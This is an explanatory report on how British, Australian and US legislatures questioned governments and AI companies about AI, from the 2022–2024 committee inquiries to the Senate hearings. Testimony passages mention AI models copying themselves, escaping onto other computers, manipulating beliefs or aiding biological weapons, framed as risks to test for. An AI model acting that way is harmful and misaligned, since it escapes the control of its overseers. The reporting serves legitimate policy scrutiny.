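Each answer costs the government an average of £219, or £17.7 million for the 80,810 questions it answered in 2025, according to *Procedure Committee proposes overhaul of the Written Parliamentary Questions system* (2026). That total is lower than Sky News's figure, probably because it leaves out questions from peers. Campbell had told the House of Commons Procedure Committee in June that it was hard to justify spending such a sum to learn which budget had paid for the cat flap at 10 Downing Street. Gavin Williamson, a Conservative member of the committee, said that anyone could get the same fact through a freedom of information request, and that MPs should not have less access than the public.

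The pressure also changed how clerks checked questions. The Table Office used to query about a quarter of them, asking the member to clarify the wording or show a factual basis. That share fell to 15 per cent in the 2024–26 session and to 6 per cent in the session that began in spring 2026, although the rules had not changed. Nick Beech, the office's acting deputy head, called this a conscious choice in response to the number of questions, which reached 800 on one Monday. Members now face fewer obstacles but get less help with wording, and departments can more easily avoid giving a clear answer when a question is vague.

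In May 2026 the clerks themselves began using an AI tool, which lists past questions that are at least 80 per cent similar to a new one. A clerk then decides whether the new question breaks the long-standing rule against asking something the government has already answered. The public learned about the tool because an MP asked about it, as Parallel Parliament shows. Bhatti told the Procedure Committee that one MP had submitted 16 questions in a day, seven of which repeated that MP's own earlier ones.

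Some Conservatives saw the tool as a way to avoid scrutiny. A party source quoted in The Spectator Australia's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026) complained that after months of blaming AI for writing questions, the authorities were using it "to stop them being asked". The evidence for this is thin, because the House's clerks run the tool, not the government, and they queried fewer questions after it was introduced than in the previous session. The tool's accuracy is a fairer worry. The Conservative MP Kevin Hollinrake asked what the House authorities had done to assess it. In September Nick Smith, answering for the House of Commons Commission, repeated the 80 per cent threshold for how alike two questions must be and offered members a demonstration. His reply, on Parallel Parliament, doesn't give the rate at which the tool misses duplicates or lists questions that are really different.

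In September 2026, the Procedure Committee recommended keeping the limit of 20 online questions per MP per sitting day and adding a limit for recesses, which had none. MPs had submitted almost 6,500 questions over that summer's recess, with seven MPs submitting more than half, according to Self (2026), in *Government backs overhaul of written parliamentary questions*. The committee proposed 20 questions for a recess of up to a week and ten for each extra week, which would have allowed each MP 70 that summer. The government accepted this in November.

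Obese-Jecty accused the government of "hiding from parliamentary scrutiny", and said that only three of the MP's last 87 oral questions had won a place in the chamber. In April, when the government was suggesting a limit, Burghart had made the stronger argument that ministers could cap the number of questions and then "fill up that limit with inadequate answers". Any cap mainly affects the opposition, which asks most of the questions. But this one is mild, because MPs can still submit 20 a day while the House is sitting, and as many more as they like on paper. The Hansard Society's comparison shows much tighter limits elsewhere, such as two a week in Norway, four a month in Germany and 12 a week in the House of Lords.

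In October 2026 Lord Nagaraju, a Labour peer, asked whether the House of Lords would try a recurring question slot on AI, given how fast the technology was moving. Lord Ponsonby, the Senior Deputy Speaker, replied that there were no plans for one and that existing procedures were flexible enough, according to UK Parliament.

To improve answers to MPs, the Commons Procedure Committee asked for a public dashboard on Parliament's website showing each department's performance, updated monthly. It also asked the Leader of the House to tell departments never to withhold from an MP anything they would have to release under the Freedom of Information Act. The House authorities already have the software for the recess limits and could apply them soon after a vote, but better answers depend on the departments.

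## What did committee inquiries in Britain and Australia find out?

Ministers can brush off a parliamentary question in a sentence or two, but committees have more time to press for an answer. From October 2022, committees in Britain and Australia held general inquiries into AI, with no AI bill before them. Most of what they published was informed opinion about what governments should do, but they also uncovered some new facts, chiefly by asking witnesses about their own budgets, legal powers and data. In the best-known example, a Meta executive gave Australian senators opposite answers in one hearing.

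### A Commons inquiry that began before ChatGPT

The Commons science committee opened its inquiry on 20 October 2022, almost six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Written evidence closed on 25 November, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, so submissions that met the deadline were written just before ChatGPT brought the subject wide public attention.

On 25 January 2023, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee put 96 questions to four witnesses, according to the transcript, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen were AI researchers at Oxford, Katherine Holden came from the trade body techUK, and Manish Patel ran Jiva.ai, a firm with an algorithm for spotting possible prostate cancer on MRI scans. Four weeks later the committee questioned Google, BT and Microsoft, followed by two computer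 scientists. It took its present name, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, later that year.

The early witnesses mostly gave their views on where AI was heading. Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK spoke of a new industrial revolution, shortly after Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Osborne thought that ChatGPT was very far from human-level intelligence but that researchers had repeatedly underestimated progress. He also took seriously the idea that AI could threaten human life, and suggested the international controls on nuclear weapons as a model for controlling it. Cohen asked members to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would kill everyone if somebody pressed it. Cohen argued that no country would race to reach the button once every country understood what it did. This argument depends on every country agreeing about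 the danger, which is difficult to achieve.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, on 31 August 2023, after hearing from 24 people and receiving more than 100 written submissions. The committee opened the report with a paragraph written by ChatGPT and disclosed this in the next one. It also advised readers not to think of AI as creating machines capable of "self-improvement and independent decisions". That advice soon became outdated, as companies were selling AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision within two years.

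The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee heard nine more witnesses and visited Boston, Washington and Brussels before publishing its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, on 28 May 2024. As the committee noted in its press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, this was the last select committee report before Parliament dissolved for a general election. The members therefore addressed their recommendations to whoever won.

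### The twelve challenges

The interim report's main result was a list of twelve problems that any system of AI rules would have to solve. The final report suggested an answer to each.

| Challenge | The problem, as the committee put it in 2023 | Its suggestion in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | AI can add to biases that society finds unacceptable | Developers and users must reduce bias, not merely admit to it |
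| Privacy | AI can identify people and use their information in unwelcome ways | Data protection rules must keep up with more capable models |
| Misrepresentation | AI can fake someone's behaviour, opinions or character | Hold to account those who do this and those who allow it |
| Access to data | Few organisations hold the very large datasets that powerful AI needs | Widen access and manage data responsibly |
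| Access to compute | Few organisations have enough computing power | Widen access |
| Black box | Some models cannot explain their results | Accept this and test what the models produce |
| Open source | Open code may help innovation, while closed code may make harms easier to regulate | Ask whether the market is competitive, whichever kind of model wins |
| Copyright | Some models use other people's work | The government should broker a licensing system |
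| Liability | Nobody has settled whether developers answer for harm that others do with their tools | Government and regulators should help to settle it, along with the courts |
| Employment | AI will disrupt jobs | Rely mainly on education |
| International coordination | The technology is global, so the rules must be too | A single global system may be neither realistic nor desirable |
| Existential risk | Some people think AI is a major threat to human life | Do not ignore it, but concentrate on present harms |

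The committee changed its mind about two of the problems on its list. In 2023 it treated unexplainable models as an obstacle to transparency rules, but by 2024 it wanted policymakers to accept that some models would stay unexplainable. It also went from calling for international rules to doubting that one global system was a good idea. The list was a convenient agenda for ministers and journalists, and the committee proposed it for the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The committee's contribution was to sort problems that specialists already knew about.

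In August 2023 the committee concluded that the coming session of Parliament would be the last chance to legislate before an election, after which no new law was likely until late 2025. It asked for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" that would at least require regulators to have regard to the government's AI principles. In December 2023 Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, revealed at a committee hearing that there would be no such bill before the election, although "every Government will have to legislate eventually". No such law had passed by late 2025.

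### Could the regulators cope?

The Conservative government planned to have each existing regulator apply five general principles to AI in its own field. This would work only if the regulators had enough money and staff, and the committee spent much of its final year finding out whether they did.

Four of the largest regulators, those for competition, finance, data protection and communications, told members that they were well placed to respond to AI. But Melanie Dawes, the chief executive of Ofcom, the communications regulator, then told a hearing that the Treasury had held Ofcom's budget flat in cash terms for many years. If the government asked Ofcom to do more on AI, she said, "we would need new resources". Ofcom was also taking on large new duties under the Online Safety Act.

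This is hard to fix because of how regulators are funded. The Financial Conduct Authority gets all its money from fees on the firms it regulates. Ofcom also charges fees, but the government caps its total spending, so higher fees alone would not let it do more. The Information Commissioner's Office gets both fees and a government grant.

In February 2024 the government had announced £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills. The committee divided this among the 14 regulators that the government had asked to publish AI plans, and calculated that each share, about £714,000, equalled 0.0085 per cent of Microsoft's reported British turnover in the year to June 2023. The comparison proves little, because a company's sales don't show how much a regulator needs to spend. Dawes's answer was stronger evidence, as was a finding by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an independent advisory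 body, that some regulators had told it tight budgets were slowing their work on AI.

The committee concluded that the problem came down to "a single word: capacity". It recommended more money, in amounts agreed with the regulators, and a possible levy on industry, but did not say how much would be enough. In 2023 it had also asked for a review of gaps in regulators' legal powers. The government agreed in February 2024, too late for that Parliament to pass any law the review might show was needed.

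### Had the government tested unreleased models?

The committee had less success with what was then called the AI Safety Institute (AISI). On 8 November 2023, a week after the Bletchley summit, Matt Clifford, who had represented the Prime Minister there, told members that leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models for the most extreme risks before release. Emran Mian, a senior official in the science department, said companies' own tests were not enough because companies were rushing to market and risked "marking their own homework".

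Greg Clark, the committee's chair, raised the agreement in the Commons on 17 April 2024, when the companies were about to release new models. He asked Donelan to confirm that AISI had been given access to them, and whether developers had made the changes AISI asked for (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024). Donelan did not say which models AISI would test. Two days later the news site Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed testing of a model, Gemini, before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet given access to their unreleased models.

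The committee repeated this report in its own final text, adding the words "if true". It called the suggestion a serious concern, since the government had set up AISI to do testing before release. Although its chair had asked the responsible minister in public and its members had questioned a senior official, the committee had no evidence of its own either way and had to rely on a journalist.

The committee asked the government to list the models that AISI had tested before release, summarise the findings, and say whether any developer had refused to make changes. It also asked ministers to name any company that had refused access and give the company's reasons. A new government replied in January 2025. By October 2025, ministers had told MPs that AISI had tested more than 30 models, still in voluntary collaboration with the companies, according to UK Parliament. In January 2026, an MP asked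 about early access to the latest models from four named companies. In the answer published by UK Parliament, the government said it does not give "a running commentary" on which models are being tested.

### The Lords on capture and safety

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee began a narrower inquiry in July 2023. It covered only large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and only the next three years. Baroness Stowell, a Conservative, chaired it, and Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, advised it. The committee's *Large language models* (2023) records the first session, on 12 September, when the witnesses were Ian Hogarth, who ran the government's AI taskforce; the head of the Alan Turing Institute; a Cambridge professor; and the policy chief of the AI company Stability AI.

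The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 witnesses, read over 900 pages of written evidence, met small businesses and visited Google. It published its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, on 2 February 2024.

One of its two sharpest warnings was about regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Some AI developers publish their models for anyone to download and adapt, while others keep theirs closed and sell access. The committee saw the two groups competing for rules that would favour them. For example, a rule that made open release very difficult would help the companies with closed models, whether or not it improved safety. The Lords wanted the government to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy, and wanted the science department and AISI to be more open about how they guarded against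 influence.

The committee's own evidence shows how hard that influence is to avoid. The committee cited six written submissions for its belief that Britain should support innovation rather than stifle it. The belief may well be right, but four of the submissions came from organisations that would profit from such a policy: Google with its AI laboratory, Meta, Microsoft, and the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The other two came from the Market Research Society and the Oxford Internet Institute.

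The second warning was that the government had moved "too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". Stowell put this to Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, in a session that UK Parliament published. She said the White Paper in March had stressed opportunity, but the emphasis moved to safety and risk once the government had created its taskforce. The government's side did not really dispute this, and wished it could speak "with equal emphasis about safety and innovation".

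The Lords thought Britain would fall behind without more support for businesses and universities. They also thought that talk of distant dangers had drawn attention away from near ones, such as cybercrime, terrorism, disinformation and child sexual abuse material. They were stricter than the government on the most powerful models. They wanted compulsory safety tests for high-risk models and said that relying on voluntary promises from a few firms would be "naïve".

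The Lords committee defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions in financial damage. It thought one unlikely in the three years to early 2027 but would not rule it out. It also found that there were no agreed warning signs, which it called an intelligence blind spot. Yet it described fears of a threat to all human life as exaggerated. That confidence about the largest danger is hard to justify when nobody has agreed on the warning signs of a smaller one. The Commons committee was more careful four months later, writing that existential risk might not be an immediate concern but that nobody should ignore it.

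The Lords were firmest about copyright. They said some technology firms were using protected work without permission and making vast sums from it, and that the government could not wait a decade for the courts. The full House did not debate the report until 21 November 2024, almost ten months after publication. Stowell opened the debate (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

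### Australia's Senate committee

The Australian Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. An inquiry might have started earlier. In an undated press release, *Labor Greens reject inquiry into artificial intelligence*, Senator James McGrath complained that Labor and the Greens had voted down a motion from the opposition Coalition (the Liberal and National parties) for a joint committee on AI.

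Tony Sheldon, a Labor senator, chaired the Australian Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, and David Shoebridge of the Greens was deputy chair (Select Committee, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2024). The committee received 245 public submissions and held six public hearings between 20 May and 11 September, five in Canberra and one in Sydney. It was due to report by 19 September, but two days before that the Senate extended the deadline to 26 November so that the committee could see how generative AI affected the American election (Select Committee, *Introduction and background*, 2024).

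The committee found few reports of deepfakes or other AI content meant to sway American voters, and the more notable fake videos and hoax bomb threats did not involve AI. At the committee's first hearing, Tom Rogers, then Australia's Electoral Commissioner, had said that electoral law did not regulate the content of political advertisements as long as they carried the proper authorisation, a statement of who is behind them. Pocock (2024) quoted this evidence in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* to argue that Australia was underprepared. Rogers's account implies that a party could publish a deepfake of a rival if it carried the proper authorisation. His testimony was somewhat new because the official who applied the law was describing its limits in public.

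### Meta's two answers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sent its global privacy policy director, Melinda Claybaugh, to the last hearing on 11 September 2024. The fullest account is *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public photos and posts* (Evans, 2024), a report for the Australian Broadcasting Corporation.

Sheldon asked whether Meta had used Australians' posts from as far back as 2007 to train its AI products. Claybaugh answered, "we have not done that". Shoebridge countered that Meta had decided to take all the photos and text from every public post on Facebook or Instagram since 2007, unless people had deliberately set their posts to private. Claybaugh replied, "Correct."

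Information Age's *Meta grilled over Australian posts used to train AI* reports Shoebridge's question and the reply in almost the same words. The denial is harder to interpret because Evans paraphrases Sheldon's question. Claybaugh may have been denying something narrower than the senators had in mind, or may have got it wrong. Either way, the second question worked better because it set out the whole practice, including the platforms, the starting year and the one exception, and asked for a yes or no.

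Sheldon also asked about children, and Claybaugh said that Meta did not use the accounts of people under 18. When he asked about public photos of his own children on his account, she acknowledged that Meta would use them. She could not say whether it used old posts by adults who had joined before they turned 18. The South Western Times' *Meta executives confirm tech giant scraping public data since 2007* quotes Shoebridge as saying that a mother who posted a picture of a child's milestone "didn't give Meta permission to learn from her child". Claybaugh replied that Meta had a "layered approach" to its safeguards.

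The senators then established that Meta was offering users in the European Union a way to opt out of AI training. Claybaugh confirmed that Australians had no equivalent beyond making their posts private. She attributed the difference to European privacy law and continuing legal questions about how it applied to AI training. Fortune's *Meta admits in Australia hearing that it trains AI on user data* (2024) said that Meta trained AI on user data because regulators had not stopped it, which is a fair reading of Claybaugh's testimony, though not her wording. Shoebridge concluded that Australians would have had the same protection under the same laws. They might also have had to wait longer for the products, since Meta had paused the launch of its AI in Europe while the law was uncertain.

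Some of this was already known. Lisa Given, an information scientist quoted in RMIT's *Facebook admits to data scraping Australian accounts, despite previous denials*, noted that reports had emerged in June that Facebook was training its AI on public posts dating from 2007. The hearing put the company's own admission on the parliamentary record, along with details about children's pictures that undercut Meta's claim that excluding under-18s' accounts showed its responsible approach.

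The committee followed up with detailed written questions, and Meta's answers reached it on 24 October. The Australian Parliament's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of the final report, describes them. Meta confirmed that it had trained its models on public Facebook and Instagram content published since 2007, reversing the earlier denial. It did not answer whether it had also used private messages from Messenger and WhatsApp. The committee asked how someone posting in 2007 could have knowingly agreed to train a technology that would not exist for over a decade. Claybaugh had said that she couldn't speak to "what people did or did not know", and the written answers added nothing. They also did not address photos of children on adults' accounts, although Claybaugh had answered that question at the hearing.

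### What Google and Amazon would not say

Google and Amazon were even less forthcoming. Tulsee Doshi, who worked on responsible AI at Google, gave one clear answer on 16 August, which was that Google did not train its models on the data of its cloud and office software customers unless they agreed. When senators asked about Gmail and Google Books, Doshi said that the models learned from "publicly available information from the web". The committee then sent a list of 28 Google products and asked which had supplied training data. Google repeated its statement about public data and referred the senators to its privacy policy.

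Matt Levey of Amazon confirmed that the company had used a "limited number of voice recordings" from its Alexa home speakers to improve the service. Amazon would not say whether it had trained AI on content from Prime Video, Kindle or Audible, saying that it did not disclose specific sources. All three companies pointed to robots.txt, a file that website owners can use to tell automated programs which pages to leave alone. This gives website owners some control, but it doesn't help people who only post on sites run by others.

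The committee printed these evasions next to the questions and used them to support its recommendation for a new law covering high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. The law would explicitly list general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, as high-risk. The committee's reasons included the companies' market power and secrecy, and it wrote that its concerns had "only intensified" through dealing with the companies directly.

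The argument is weak in one respect, because a company's refusal to describe its training data is good evidence that outsiders cannot check the data, but it doesn't show that the resulting model is dangerous. The senators also had evidence of secrecy from Stanford University's index of how much developers disclose, which in May 2024 scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 49 out of 100, Google's Gemini at 47 and Amazon's Titan at 41. They went further than the evidence when they accused the companies of "overt and explicit theft" of Australians' copyright work, because it was for the courts to decide whether such training breaks the law.

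Most of the rest was opinion, taken from submissions and attributed to those who sent them. The Law Council supplied the list of uses that Europe had banned, and industry groups argued that existing laws were enough. The numbers also tended to be second-hand. The Australian Parliament's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers* quotes the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisers, repeating someone else's estimate that generative AI could add up to A$115 billion to the economy by 2030. The Commission had warned that a sound forecast was difficult, but the Coalition's dissenting senators left out that warning when they used the figure to argue against red tape.

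### How the senators disagreed

British committees normally publish one report in the name of the whole committee. A member who disagrees can propose amendments, which appear with any votes in the formal minutes. Australian senators can attach their own views to the report, so the Senate's report on AI has a Labor chair's text followed by a Coalition dissent and comments from the Greens and from the independent senator David Pocock.

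James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, writing for the Coalition in *Dissenting report*, wanted an AI law only "as a last resort", for gaps that the government could not close by amending existing laws. They thought a list of high-risk uses was unnecessary if the general definition was good enough. They also opposed treating every use of AI that affects people's rights at work as high-risk, and disagreed with a submission that called the monitoring of keystrokes and emails dehumanising. They criticised the government for doing "absolutely nothing" about AI in two years. That fits awkwardly with calling a new law a last resort, although they could reply that the government had not amended the old laws either.

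Pocock supported all of the chair's recommendations but wanted them sooner. He asked for a bill in the next sitting period, a ban on AI in electoral material, and a national AI safety centre. The Australian Greens regretted that the final report had no overarching strategy to bring Australia into line with Europe, Britain or California. Although their own senator was deputy chair, they had already criticised the October interim report on elections because it proposed no remedies in time for the vote due in 2025.

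The senators disagreed about regulation, but nearly all were critical of Meta, Google and Amazon, partly because they had heard the same witnesses. The Labor chair's text called the companies' avoidance of questions disappointing, and Pocock complained of their "continued disdain" for governments. McGrath and Reynolds noted that, when asked whether they had trained models on copyrighted works, the companies had variously not answered, said that building such models without such works was impossible, or said that they had used so much data that nobody could know.

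### Committees on government AI and on schools

Australia's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit began its inquiry on 12 September 2024, the day after Claybaugh's evidence, according to the committee's *Introduction*. Its stated purpose was to examine how public bodies use AI and whether the existing rules are good enough.

The committee published its report, "Proceed with caution", in 2025, according to Mondaq's *The growth of AI use amongst government agencies*. Its main message, as summarised in the Australian Parliament's *Inquiry into the use and governance of artificial intelligence systems*, was a prediction that AI would soon outpace the government's ability to control its own use of it unless ministers acted. The Australian Parliament's *List of recommendations* includes compulsory rules for AI across the federal public service and a ban on using AI for surveillance of its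 staff. The committee also wanted clear limits on AI's role in official decisions, and compulsory training.

Limits on automated decisions matter in Australia because of Robodebt, a scheme that used automated calculations to send welfare recipients unlawful debt notices. Like the earlier royal commission on Robodebt, the Senate committee recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services.

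The House of Representatives began an inquiry into generative AI in education in 2023, some months before the Senate's inquiry. The Australian Parliament lists it among several committee inquiries that touched on AI, including others on digital workplaces, civics education and the power of international digital platforms. Dividing the subject this way let committees ask about the effects on a particular group, such as pupils, but it meant that no committee dealt with AI as a whole until the Senate set one up.

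### Speed, witnesses and new information

Britain started sooner. The Commons committee held its first hearing eight weeks after ChatGPT's release and published its interim report at nine months. The Senate's final report came almost exactly two years after the release, as its Coalition members pointed out. The Lords and Senate inquiries took about the same time, while the Commons inquiry took more than twice as long.

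| Committee | Opened | Final report | Time taken | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons science committee | October 2022 | May 2024 | 19 months | 33 witnesses, over 100 submissions |
| Lords communications committee | July 2023 | February 2024 | About 7 months | 41 witnesses, over 900 pages of written evidence |
| Senate select committee | March 2024 | November 2024 | 8 months | Six public hearings, 245 public submissions |

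The figures in the evidence column aren't directly comparable, because the British committees counted witnesses, while the Australian Senate committee's introduction counts submissions and hearings and lists witnesses in an appendix. The number of witnesses also doesn't show how much a committee learned. The Lords committee heard 41 but based its strongest criticism largely on a change in government policy that anyone could follow from public documents. In Canberra, an exchange between one witness and two senators produced the most widely reported fact of any of these inquiries.

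The difference lies mainly in what members asked. To judge by the evidence they cited, the British committees mostly asked experts and companies how the government should handle AI, which invites opinions. Dawes's evidence about Ofcom's budget was an exception, because only Ofcom could say how it was coping. The senators asked companies about their own conduct, named the products and the years, and sent written questions when the answers were vague. They still could not make Meta, Google or Amazon open their records, and the Commons committee's trouble with AISI suggests that precise questions do not always work. Clark's question in April 2024 was as specific as any Shoebridge asked, but the minister did not answer it.

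The British government responded to the final Commons report after seven months and a change of government. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, more than 16 months after the committee finished its inquiry.

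## What did hearings and closed forums in the US Congress bring out?

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before the US Senate in May 2023, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, did so two months later. Neither was under subpoena. Meta, by contrast, sent a privacy director to testify to Australia's senators. At his 2023 hearing, Altman asked Congress to license the most powerful AI systems, but he had dropped that proposal by the time he returned in 2025. Senators also invited executives and their critics to a series of closed forums in late 2023, and the House set up a task force.

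### Turns, written questions and letters

At a hearing, each witness makes a short statement, and then members take turns asking questions, usually for five minutes each. Answers count towards that time, so a long answer uses up the member's turn. Afterwards members can send written "questions for the record", and the committee prints the answers with the transcript. Printing can be slow. The volume for a September 2023 hearing, which includes three witnesses' written answers, is dated 2025.

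Letters are quicker than hearings. In July 2024 Brian Schatz and four other senators wrote to Altman about safety at OpenAI, asking among other things whether the company would let government agencies test its next major model before release. Within two weeks Altman announced that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access. The talks may have begun before the letter arrived, so the senators may only have hastened the announcement.

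### Six hearings on "Oversight of AI"

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the longest series of hearings on AI and gave each senator seven minutes. Its chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, both said that Congress had failed on social media and should not repeat the mistake. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) reports that the subcommittee heard 21 witnesses in 15 hours over six hearings, and argues that senators took up many of the industry's assumptions.

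| Date | Subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Rules for AI | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) |
| 25 July 2023 | Principles for regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) |
| 12 September 2023 | Legislation | William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
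| 10 January 2024 | Journalism | Two media trade bodies, the publisher Condé Nast, Jeff Jarvis (City University of New York) |
| 16 April 2024 | Election deepfakes | New Hampshire's secretary of state, three AI company chiefs |
| 17 September 2024 | Insiders' perspectives | Helen Toner and William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), David Evan Harris (formerly Meta) |

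### Altman asks for a licence

Blumenthal opened the first hearing by playing a recording that imitated his voice. Software trained on his speeches had produced the audio, and ChatGPT had written the words. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them".

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which rules they would make if they were in charge for a day. Altman proposed three, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). A new agency would license AI development above a certain capability level and could revoke licences. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers. Independent auditors would check the results.

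Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman where the threshold for licensing would be. Altman said that the easiest measure was the computing power that went into a model, but that a list of dangerous abilities would be more accurate. Pressed for examples, he suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He had already told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing because of what future models might do, rather than what existing ones could do.

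Americans for Prosperity, a campaign group that favours free markets, argued in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* that licences would burden competitors with compliance costs and help China to catch up. Altman had told senators that a licensing threshold would spare start-ups, open-source projects and academic researchers. But OpenAI's real rivals were the companies about to cross that threshold. They would need a licence too, and a market leader could absorb the cost more easily. OpenAI's support was therefore weak evidence in favour of licensing, though that does not make licensing a bad idea.

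The other witnesses and senators disagreed about how to enforce any rules. Montgomery said IBM did not think a new agency was necessary and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. When Senator Cory Booker later asked whether she could imagine needing a nimble agency to monitor AI, she replied, "Oh, absolutely." Hawley feared regulatory capture and wanted to let people sue AI companies instead. Marcus objected that a lawsuit could take a decade, and Hawley questioned whether Congress would be any faster.

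Most of this was opinion, but Altman also disclosed a few facts about OpenAI. When Hawley asked whether he would join a call for a six-month pause, Altman said the company had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 to release it, was not training GPT-5, and had no plans to start within six months.

Witnesses sometimes followed up when another witness had not fully answered a senator's question. Blumenthal said that his worst nightmare was mass unemployment and asked Altman for his. Altman talked about jobs at some length. Two answers later, Marcus pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear and said he doubted it was unemployment. Altman then said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". The senators might have moved on if a rival expert had not been testifying alongside him.

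### Seven minutes on copyright

Marsha Blackburn's questioning in that first hearing shows how time limits favour the witness. Blackburn, who represents Tennessee, wanted to know whether OpenAI was using the work of Nashville's songwriters. Over the weekend she had asked for a song in the style of the country singer Garth Brooks and got something close to one of his. She suspected that OpenAI had trained Jukebox, its experimental music generator, on his recordings.

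Blackburn spent part of her time on introductory remarks about Nashville businesses and privacy law, then asked Altman who would own an AI-generated song. He replied that creators deserved control over their work. She asked how OpenAI would pay them, and he said that it was talking to artists. She then asked whether he favoured something like SoundExchange, which collects royalties from digital radio. Altman had not heard of it, and Blackburn told him to get back to her.

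Blackburn asked Altman whether he would commit not to train AI on artists' copyrighted songs, or use their voices, without their consent. Altman answered that Jukebox was a research release and not a product. Blackburn then brought up Napster, the file-sharing service that had cost musicians a lot of money. Altman agreed with her about Napster but did not make the commitment. She asked two more questions, about the Copyright Office and privacy, before her time expired.

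A lawyer with an hour for questions would have repeated the consent question until Altman answered yes or no. Blackburn could still have asked it in writing, but the printed record lists no written questions from her. Senator Thom Tillis, who is not listed as present, asked in writing what records OpenAI kept of the works used to train ChatGPT and Jukebox, and whether creators would get any control.

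Altman (2023) replied in *Questions for the Record* on 22 June, five weeks after the hearing. He wrote that OpenAI did keep records, and that most of its publicly accessible training text came from sources such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. For Jukebox, he referred Tillis to a 2020 research paper. On control, he pointed out that website owners could block Common Crawl, much the same answer that Meta, Google and Amazon later gave Australia's senators.

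He also wrote that OpenAI did not believe "anyone's ability to learn from a work should be restricted", though he had said in the hearing that creators deserved control. His written answer is close to a no, and is the closest thing in the record to a reply to Blackburn.

At the hearing, Altman promised to send Kennedy more on the tests a model should have to pass before release. Kennedy followed up in writing, asking for a specific list of the tests OpenAI itself used. Altman enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, which describes the risks the company had examined, and explained its procedure. A safety board reviewed models that were likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. Sometimes OpenAI set a numerical target, such as refusing a certain percentage of harmful requests. At other times it judged whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a point it considered safe enough.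 Altman did not give a fixed list, so he was recommending that Congress impose a kind of test that his own company did not yet consistently apply.

### Amodei on biological weapons

At the second, smaller hearing, Amodei told the subcommittee that Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could help people misuse biology. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google. Existing AI tools could fill in some of those steps, "incompletely and unreliably", but he saw a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years.

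He wanted outsiders and government experts to test the safety of any new model before it came out, tighter control over the supply of chips, and money for research on testing. He said it was not easy to find all of a system's bad behaviour without first releasing it widely, which creates the danger. Blumenthal thought the safety promises that seven companies had just made to the White House were a start, but "unspecific and unenforceable".

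Amodei was describing his own company's research, and his opening statement did not say how many steps the models had completed or how often they failed, but his warning was specific enough to check later. In September 2024 Saunders told the same subcommittee that OpenAI's newest system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told the senators that the right regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of 100. He did not say how he had calculated this, and Blumenthal moved on to the next witness without asking. Russell proposed that developers should have to shut down any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. His team had spent three years negotiating with a large social media platform for voluntary access to its data before the platform pulled out.

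When Hawley asked about Anthropic's ownership, Amodei could not remember exactly how much of the company belonged to Google, according to the hearing's transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Hawley cited press reports of $300 million for at least 10 per cent, and Amodei agreed that the figures sounded "broadly correct". He added that Google controlled no board seats and that the deal committed Anthropic to spending money on Google's cloud. Asked whether there were plans to build Anthropic's chatbot Claude into Google's search engine, he said only that this was not happening at present.

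Amodei offered to follow up on the exact stake. The printed record of that hearing contains no written questions or answers, so any reply he sent does not appear there.

### Microsoft says yes, Nvidia says science fiction

By September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley had a plan to show witnesses. It called for licences for companies developing high-risk AI, an independent oversight body, disclosure rules and legal liability for harm. Smith, Microsoft's president, endorsed the plan and asked for "safety brakes" on any AI that controlled infrastructure such as a power grid or water supply.

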